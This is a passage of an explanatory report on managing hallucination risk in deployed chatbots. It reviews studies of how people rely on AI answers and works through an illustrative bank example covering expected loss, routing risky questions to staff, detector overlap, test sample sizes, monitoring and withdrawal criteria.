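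### Explanations and source links

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested what makes people without special expertise accept an answer. They gave each of 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, along with a reply to each question from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong. Some replies included an explanation, some included links to sources, and some included both.

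| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. An explanation made people more likely to accept any answer, more confident and less curious. When the answer was wrong and had no links, adding an explanation cut the share who said they would ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%.

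Source links worked better, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by ten points. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. They still ended up with the wrong answer almost two-thirds of the time, although the links led to real and mostly accurate pages.

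Links can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with passages from guidelines or a textbook, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

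The physicians also rated whether each passage supported the assistant's answer. The table covers the decisions in which either the physician's first answer or the assistant's was right, but not both.

| | Physician saw support in a passage | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Assistant wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

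The physicians almost always rejected a wrong answer when no passage seemed to support it, but usually accepted it when one did. A passage about the right disease can seem to support an answer without containing the fact the answer depends on.

The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't vary the passages at random, so a wrong answer that was plausible for other reasons could have led physicians both to see support and to switch.

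### Warnings, confidence labels and forced checks

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. Whatever its value as a legal defence, the notice does not help readers tell a false answer from a true one, because it appears beside both. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) similarly argues that static disclaimers may protect people poorly when the stakes are high.

The largest experiment on warnings concerns flattery rather than false facts. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning them about this. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them. A warning about hallucination might work better, since readers can look up a fact, but a deployer shouldn't assume so.

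Doubt expressed in the answer itself seems more useful. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied less on a model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. This helps only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong. If it hedges on everything, readers will also reject correct answers.

A label can have the same effect if it varies with the answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training, who worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic light for each case. Each rating averaged the outputs of three language models from different families.

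The physicians with these aids scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be large or barely noticeable. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The planted errors were clinically significant, so they may have been easier for the three models to detect than a subtle hallucination. A green light on a false answer could do the same damage as a passage that seems to support the answer.

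A deployer can also force people to stop and think. *Is That Clear?* cites studies in which such steps reduced over-reliance, though users liked them less, and another in which people relied less on wrong advice when checking was more worthwhile. But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had to rate every passage before giving a final answer, and they still gave up 15 of the 23 right answers when a passage seemed to support the wrong one. Asking for something more specific than a judgement of support may help. For example, the home insurer could have its staff enter the number of days from the policy before they see the chatbot's draft.

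### The conditions for catching errors

Review is most likely to work when the reviewer has relevant expertise, enough time and a source to check against, and when errors are frequent enough to hold the reviewer's attention. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

Expertise helps people reject wrong AI suggestions, but it isn't enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

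Experts can use their knowledge when they have a source independent of the model. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and at least one scan. Those who received step-by-step explanations from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A bare diagnosis or a ranked list of five possibilities did not significantly improve accuracy.

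Explanations misled the participants in Kim and colleagues' study but apparently helped these radiologists, who could compare each step with the scan. The step-by-step advice was also right more often than the diagnoses given alone (80% of cases compared with 75%), so better checking may not explain the whole gain.

Pathologists also did well with an AI system that reads images of lung tissue. In the randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations, and improvements were more common. But the 0.6% is a share of all observations, including the many in which the advice was presumably right, so it doesn't show how often the pathologists rejected wrong advice.

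Time matters because checking is slow. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. A lawyer who receives a brief just before the deadline can't open every case. But the physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

The evidence on attention is the weakest. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed over-reliance on automation to how people allocate their attention. On that view, a busy reviewer will look less closely at a system that is nearly always right. These experiments don't test this properly because the systems in them were wrong so often. Half of the answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment were wrong, as were 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram study.

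If 3% of a chatbot's answers are false, a reviewer who reads them all sees about 32 true answers for each false one and will probably miss more of the false ones than the experiments suggest. Automatic flags can help by selecting a set of answers in which a larger share are false. In the earlier detector example, about 18% of flagged answers were false.

### What checking costs

Suppose the insurer's staff answer emails about cover. Without AI, an employee takes six minutes to look up the policy and write a reply, and 1% of the replies are false. A model could draft the replies instead, but 10% of its drafts are false.

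The numbers in this example are invented. Skimming a draft reply takes an employee one minute and catches a fifth of the false drafts. Comparing the draft with a linked policy clause takes 3.5 minutes and catches four-fifths. Without a link, the check takes six minutes because the employee has to find the clause. Rewriting a draft found to be false takes another six minutes. The calculation doesn't account for mistakes in the rewritten replies.

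| Method | Minutes per reply | False replies per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee works without AI | 6.0 | 10 |
| Employee skims the draft | 1.1 | 80 |
| Employee checks a linked clause | 4.0 | 20 |
| Employee finds the clause, then checks | 6.5 | 20 |

Checking without a link is slower than working without AI and produces twice as many false replies. With a link, the insurer saves about 34 hours per 1,000 replies but sends ten more false ones. This trade-off is worthwhile if a false reply does less harm than losing about 3.4 hours of staff time.

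It may be optimistic to assume that the insurer's staff would catch four-fifths of the errors. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study resisted wrong advice in 65% of the cases where their own first answer was right. If the staff caught 65% of the false drafts, they would send 35 false replies per 1,000, and the arrangement would save time only if each one took up less than about 1.4 hours.

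Language models can save little time on difficult work. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the two groups, 50 physicians in all, averaged 519 seconds per case with the model and 565 without it. Their median scores were 76% and 74%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

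The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had access to it gained little from its better answers. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians using the assistant also did no better than the assistant alone. Reviewers can reject true answers as well as accept false ones, and when the model is more accurate than they are, their changes may make the results worse.

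## How should a risk manager combine and test the controls?

Suppose a US bank has a customer-service chatbot that gives 100,000 answers a month about fees, cards and payments. With the original system prompt, 4% of the answers are false. All the bank's figures are illustrative, so a real deployer would have to use its own measurements.

The bank can rewrite the prompt, improve the documents, run a detector or pass answers to staff. Each control takes resources and misses some errors. To choose between them, the bank's risk manager needs to know how much harm a false answer would do, which depends on what the customer asked.

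### What official guidance offers

The main American guidance on generative AI is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST calls hallucination "confabulation", a term that covers confident false statements as well as output that departs from the input or contradicts the model's earlier output. NIST published the profile in July 2024, before any of today's leading models existed. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST is revising the parent framework, but it still lists the 2024 profile for generative AI.

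The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) covers AI management in general. An organisation that follows it assesses its AI risks, monitors and audits its systems, and corrects what goes wrong. The European edition, which NEN sells in the Netherlands as *Information technology* (2026), is identical. The Estonian standards body EVS notes that the standard follows the same pattern as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for IT security, so a bank that already uses one of those can probably extend its audits to AI.

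The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the sector regulator for US national banks, issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026 and announced it in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI, following a recent executive order. In the framework, the OCC (2026) includes customer service among the uses that examiners may evaluate, and suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm. The framework creates no enforceable requirements, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

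This guidance helps with the process but doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. NIST advises organisations to set minimum performance thresholds before they approve a deployment, but it doesn't suggest any. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for managing risk and leaves the acceptable error rate to the organisation. The OCC suggests matching thresholds to the consequences of each use. This is reasonable, since an error rate that is fine for questions about opening hours could be dangerously high for questions about payments. But without a specified limit, a bank can follow all the guidance and still accept far too many false answers.

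### List the uses and grade them by harm

The bank first lists every place where it uses a language model. Besides the chatbot, these might include a tool that drafts emails for staff and an assistant built into software the bank bought for another purpose. NIST suggests recording each system's underlying model and version, its known problems, and who oversees it. It also suggests a written policy on which embedded tools the inventory can leave out, because people tend to forget these tools without one.

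According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document details of each use under the OCC framework, including what the system is and is not for, which data it can access, what actions it can take, and when a person must review its output or suspend the system.

The bank then grades each use of the chatbot by the harm a false answer could do. A single grade for the whole chatbot would be too coarse because the questions it receives differ so much.

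| Question | What a false answer could do | Can the bank put it right? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the branch open? | Waste a trip | An apology is usually enough | Low |
| How long do I have to dispute a card payment? | Make the customer miss the deadline and lose $400 | Usually, with a refund | Medium |
| Can I recall a wire transfer? | Lead a business to send $1 million that it can't get back | Rarely | High |

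The grade doesn't depend on how advanced the model is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based program that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers system failures and foreseeable misuse. For a chatbot, foreseeable misuse would include customers asking about topics it was never meant to handle.

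### Calculate the expected loss

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. For false answers, the bank can multiply five numbers:

expected loss = N × f × m × a × c

Here N is the number of answers, f is the share that are false, m is the share of false answers that get past the checks, a is the share of those that customers act on, and c is the average cost when they do.

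Suppose a better prompt cuts false answers from 4% to 3%, and a detector stops 70% of the false answers that remain. Customers act on 5% of the false answers they receive, and each of those costs $400. The expected loss per month is

100,000 × 0.03 × 0.30 × 0.05 × $400 = $18,000

Customers receive 900 false answers and act on 45 of them. The $18,000 is the residual risk, the expected harm that remains after all the controls.

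Now suppose that one in every 10,000 false answers that reach customers also leads to a $1 million loss, such as the wire transfer in the table. With 900 false answers a month, this adds 900 × 0.0001 × $1,000,000 = $90,000, raising the expected monthly loss to $108,000. These $1 million losses would happen only about once every 11 months, but they account for five-sixths of the expected loss.

The bank could easily overlook that error. It has a 58% chance of getting through the first six months without a million-dollar loss. In that case, the average monthly loss would be about $18,000, and the chatbot would look much safer than it is.

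The least certain inputs are usually the share of false answers that customers act on and the probability of the rare error. NIST acknowledges that the scale and impact of confabulations are hard to estimate. The bank should repeat the calculation with pessimistic values. The total would be $27,000 if the rare error were a tenth as likely and $918,000 if it were ten times as likely.

Even a rough dollar estimate of the chatbot's risk lets managers compare it with the bank's other risks. For this reason, a draft described in NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) encourages organisations to express technology risks, including AI risks, in financial terms.

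### Decide which questions the chatbot must not answer

NIST suggests setting criteria for the kinds of queries an application should refuse. One sensible criterion is that the bank should send a question to staff if the expected loss from letting the chatbot answer is greater than the cost of having a person answer.

With all the controls in place, the expected loss is $18,000 across 100,000 ordinary answers, or 18 cents each. If staff cost $6 per question, sending them ordinary questions would waste money.

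Wire transfers are different. Suppose customers ask 500 questions a month about them, and these questions account for all of the $90,000 risk, or $180 per question. Having staff answer them all would cost $3,000 a month.

A line in the system prompt that forbids answers about wire transfers is worth having, but models don't follow such instructions reliably enough to protect against a million-dollar loss. It is safer to have separate software identify these questions and forward them before the model sees them. The software will also miss some, because a customer may write "send money to my supplier in Spain" without using the word "wire". If the software misses 5% of the questions, and the missed questions are no riskier than the rest, $4,500 of the $90,000 remains.

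Questions that the bank's documents don't answer are also good candidates for refusal. For example, a customer may ask whether the bank will approve her mortgage. No retrieval system can find the answer, because nobody has made the decision yet.

### Start with the prompt, then compare the other controls

A better prompt is a sensible first control because it needs no new software and adds very little to the cost of each answer. In the example, it reduces the expected loss due to ordinary errors from $80,000 to $60,000 a month, a saving that would pay for several days of rewriting and testing.

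The saving is smaller if the prompt works by making the model abstain. If the model withholds two right answers for every wrong one, as in Şenol's experiment, the bank avoids 1,000 wrong answers but loses 2,000 right ones, and staff must handle 3,000 more questions. At $6 each, those questions cost $18,000 and reduce the net saving to $2,000.

The detector also adds staff costs. Suppose it flags 10% of true answers as well as 70% of false ones, and staff handle each flagged answer for $6. The table below assumes that staff correct all the false answers they see, that wire transfers already go to people, and that the better prompt doesn't increase abstention.

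| Controls | False answers that reach customers | Expected loss | Cost of handling flags | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 4,000 | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Better prompt | 3,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Better prompt, detector on every answer | 900 | $18,000 | $70,800 | $88,800 |
| Better prompt, detector on card disputes only | 1,950 | $39,000 | $11,400 | $50,400 |

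The option with the fewest false answers is the most expensive. Running the detector on every answer prevents $42,000 of losses but costs $70,800, because most flags are false alarms. The last row assumes that card disputes account for 10,000 answers, of which 15% are false. Errors are common enough in card disputes that the detector prevents more losses than it costs.

If the average loss per error were more than about $1,130 instead of $400, running the detector on every answer would be the cheapest option. The bank might also choose it because of factors not in the table, such as complaints, legal costs and the loss of customers who no longer trust the chatbot. It could handle low-risk flags more cheaply, for instance by having the software search again and write a new answer.

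### When controls miss the same errors

The figure of 900 false answers is correct only if the detector stops 70% of the errors that remain under the new prompt. Suppose the bank measured the 70% with the original prompt, when 4,000 answers were false. The detector stopped 2,800 and missed 1,200. If the better prompt then removes 1,000 errors that the detector would have stopped, the same 1,200 still reach customers. The expected loss is then $24,000 rather than $18,000, the same as with the detector alone.

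The same problem arises with two detectors. If each one misses 30% of false answers, it is tempting to multiply 30% by 30% and conclude that only 9% get past both, or 270 of the 3,000. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The two calculations agree only if the second detector is as good at catching the errors the first one missed as it is at catching errors in general. This is unlikely, because some errors are harder to detect than others. Suppose 2,000 of the false answers are easy to catch and 1,000 are hard.

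| Errors | Number | Share missed by each detector | Number missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2,000 | 5% | 5 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 80% | 640 |
| All | 3,000 | 30% | 645 |

Each detector still misses 30% of false answers on its own, but 645 get past both, more than twice the 270 expected from multiplying the two miss rates. The second detector stops only 28% of the false answers that the first let through.

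Experiments show similar overlaps. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, stating the penalty helped GPT-5 much less when the consistency check was already in place. A second control doesn't always help even when it targets a different kind of error. In an experiment with class diagrams, Rahmanian and colleagues followed the prompt rules with a review for mismatches between a model's reasoning and its finished diagram. Although the rules dealt with other kinds of error, the review brought no consistent further benefit.

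NIST warns that organisations that rely on the same model become vulnerable to the same failures, a problem it calls "algorithmic monoculture". A bank can create a smaller version of this problem by using one model both to write answers and to judge them.

Controls that use different information, such as a consistency check and a lookup in the fee database, are less likely to overlap. Human reviewers are not fully independent of the detector, because a plausible answer with a relevant-looking source can get past both.

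The bank can measure the overlap by running all its controls together on answers it knows to be false. If the detectors were independent, about 18 of 200 such answers would get through. In the example above, about 43 would. The bank should use the measured figure in the expected-loss calculation instead of a product of catch rates.

### Test on the bank's own questions

NIST advises against drawing conclusions from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments", and recommends testing in real-world conditions. The best test questions are ones the bank's customers have asked, with personal details removed. Real customers misspell product names, leave out which account they mean and ask two things at once. Before launch, the bank can take these questions from its emails and call records.

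A random sample shows how often the chatbot is wrong overall, but it contains few questions about rare topics. Among 300 random questions, only one or two would be about wire transfers. The bank therefore needs a separate sample for each high-risk topic. If it includes these samples in the overall error rate, it should weight each topic by how often customers ask about it.

The test also needs questions that the chatbot can't answer from its documents. These should be about real products that the documents omit, since models abstain more readily on invented ones. For every question, the testers record whether the chatbot answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained. If they counted only wrong answers, a prompt that makes the chatbot decline half of all questions could look like a success.

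Whoever writes the prompt should not see all the test questions. The bank can split them into two sets, use one to improve the prompt, and save the other for the final test. Suppose it tries 20 prompts on the same 300 questions, each prompt has a true error rate of 4%, and their errors are independent. The average prompt will get 12 wrong, but the best of the 20 will get about six wrong, and the bank will believe it has halved the error rate. On 300 held-out questions, the winning prompt would probably go back to about 12 errors.

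NIST also recommends that the people who run structured feedback exercises, such as attempts to provoke failures, not be directly involved in developing the system.

### How many answers are enough?

Suppose testers check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

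(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.99%

If a test finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers tested. Finding no errors in 300 answers is therefore still compatible with an error rate of about 1%, or nearly 1,000 false answers a month at this bank.

| Answers checked, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | False answers per 100,000 at that rate |
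|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

A single error raises the upper bound on the error rate considerably. One error in 300 answers gives a bound of about 1.6%, and three errors give about 2.6%.

Requiring the chatbot to give 300 answers with no errors would also be too strict for this bank's plan. At 900 false answers per 100,000, an error rate of 0.9%, the chatbot would fail that test 93% of the time. The bank has to choose the pass mark and sample size together, so that a system that meets its target usually passes and one that misses it badly usually fails.

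Comparing two prompts often takes more questions than people expect. If the bank tested each prompt on a different set of questions, it would need about 5,300 questions per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 4% to 3%. On 300 questions, the expected result is 12 errors against nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The test needs fewer questions if both prompts get the same ones, because only the questions on which they differ affect the comparison. If the new prompt corrects 1.5% of the answers and makes another 0.5% wrong, about 1,600 questions are enough. A smaller bank that can't test that many could use questions where errors are common, as long as it doesn't treat the result as its overall error rate.

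Testing can't establish how often the million-dollar error happens. In the example, it occurs about once in 1.1 million answers. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the bank would need more than three million answers without such an error, which is almost three years of traffic. This is another reason to keep wire transfers away from the chatbot rather than rely on tests.

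These calculations assume that the testers recognise every false answer. If they miss one in five, the upper bound after 300 answers with no errors found rises from 1.0% to about 1.2%. The bank can estimate how many errors the testers miss by putting some known errors among the answers.

### Retest after every change

A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt, settings and documents. Morrison Foerster says the OCC framework includes reassessment after a material change, and NIST recommends reassessing a supplier's model after a deployer fine-tunes it or adds retrieval. But neither defines how large a change must be to require a new test.

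A new model may make different errors, so the bank has to remeasure both the error rate and the detector's 70% catch rate. A new line in the prompt can fix one kind of answer but make others worse, as warnings about false premises did, so the bank also has to retest unrelated questions.

The bank also needs to retest after adding new documents, because the search may still find the old ones. It has to update the answer key before the retest. If it raises its overdraft fee from $30 to $35, a tester with the old key will mark the correct fee as an error.

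A full test after every small edit would be too expensive. Instead, the bank can have software run a fixed set of perhaps 200 important questions after each change and every night, and save the full test for before any new model goes live. The nightly run can reveal a change that the supplier didn't announce. Staff will keep adjusting the prompt until it passes the fixed set, which makes the set less informative over time, so the bank needs to replace some of the questions regularly.

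The bank should keep the results with the exact model version, prompt and document dates. This record helps staff trace a fault. It could also matter in court, since Cai reports that a provider's safeguards against hallucination helped it avoid liability in Hangzhou.

### Monitor the live system

NIST names confabulation among the risks to monitor after deployment. Customer complaints are useful but incomplete, because a customer who believes a false answer has no reason to complain. The bank also needs to check a random sample of the answers customers received.

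The bank has to sample enough answers to notice a change in the error rate. Suppose the rate is normally 0.9% and the bank checks 300 answers a month. It might raise an alarm at seven errors, which would happen by chance in only about 2% of normal months. But if the error rate doubled to 1.8%, this alarm would go off in only about 30% of months. With 1,000 answers a month and an alarm at 16 errors, false alarms would be about as rare, and the bank would notice the doubling in 71% of months.

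Good average performance can hide a serious error. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC framework covers monitoring of both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. To catch the rare events, the bank could have staff read every answer that mentions a wire transfer, since the chatbot should give almost none. NIST also suggests recording cases in which people overrule the system and near-misses, such as a false answer that the detector stopped.

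Companies that publish results from live chatbots usually report measures other than the false-answer rate. In February 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. It said that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25% and that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. These were the company's own figures, and none of them measures how often the assistant gave false answers. A customer who receives a wrong answer politely and within two minutes may well be satisfied and not ask again.

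In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The case shows that early figures can be encouraging even when there is a problem with quality, though it doesn't show that hallucination caused the problem.

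### Set the conditions for withdrawal in advance

It is easier to agree on when to switch a chatbot off before launch than during an incident, when its owners have a reason to wait for more evidence. NIST recommends specific criteria for deactivating a system and a procedure for passing incidents to the people responsible for risk. It leaves the criteria to the organisation. The bank might choose these:

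| What happens | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| The chatbot gives a customer a false answer about recalling a wire transfer | Switches off all answers about payments the same day and phones the customer |
| The monthly sample of 1,000 contains 16 or more false answers | Returns to the last version that passed the full test, if the supplier still offers it |
| The fixed questions fail after a model change that nobody announced | Shows only texts that staff have approved until a full test is complete |
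| Several customers received the same wrong fee | Corrects the source, then uses its logs to find and contact everyone affected |

The bank also needs a replacement ready in case it withdraws the chatbot. If each of the 100,000 monthly questions took a member of staff six minutes, the bank would need 10,000 hours a month, or more than 60 full-time employees, and it is unlikely to have that many available. A realistic fallback might combine a search page and approved answers for simple questions with staff for urgent ones. The bank should test this fallback in advance.

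The bank also needs to know whom to call when an AI incident occurs. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May 2026 meeting about AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work. Until that division is clearer, the bank can include notice periods and a duty to report serious incidents in its contract with the supplier.

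Apple's experience shows the value of being able to withdraw part of a system. In December 2024, an iPhone feature that summarised notifications produced a false headline under the BBC's name. It stated that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and Apple at first planned to label the summaries more clearly. After more false headlines, it suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps in January 2025, about five weeks after the complaint, but kept it running for other apps.

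A bad summary of a group chat rarely does much harm, while a false headline can damage both the person it names and the publisher. Apple could treat the two differently because its software could identify the app each notification came from. A bank's chatbot receives every question through the same text box, so before launch the bank has to build a way to switch off a single topic.
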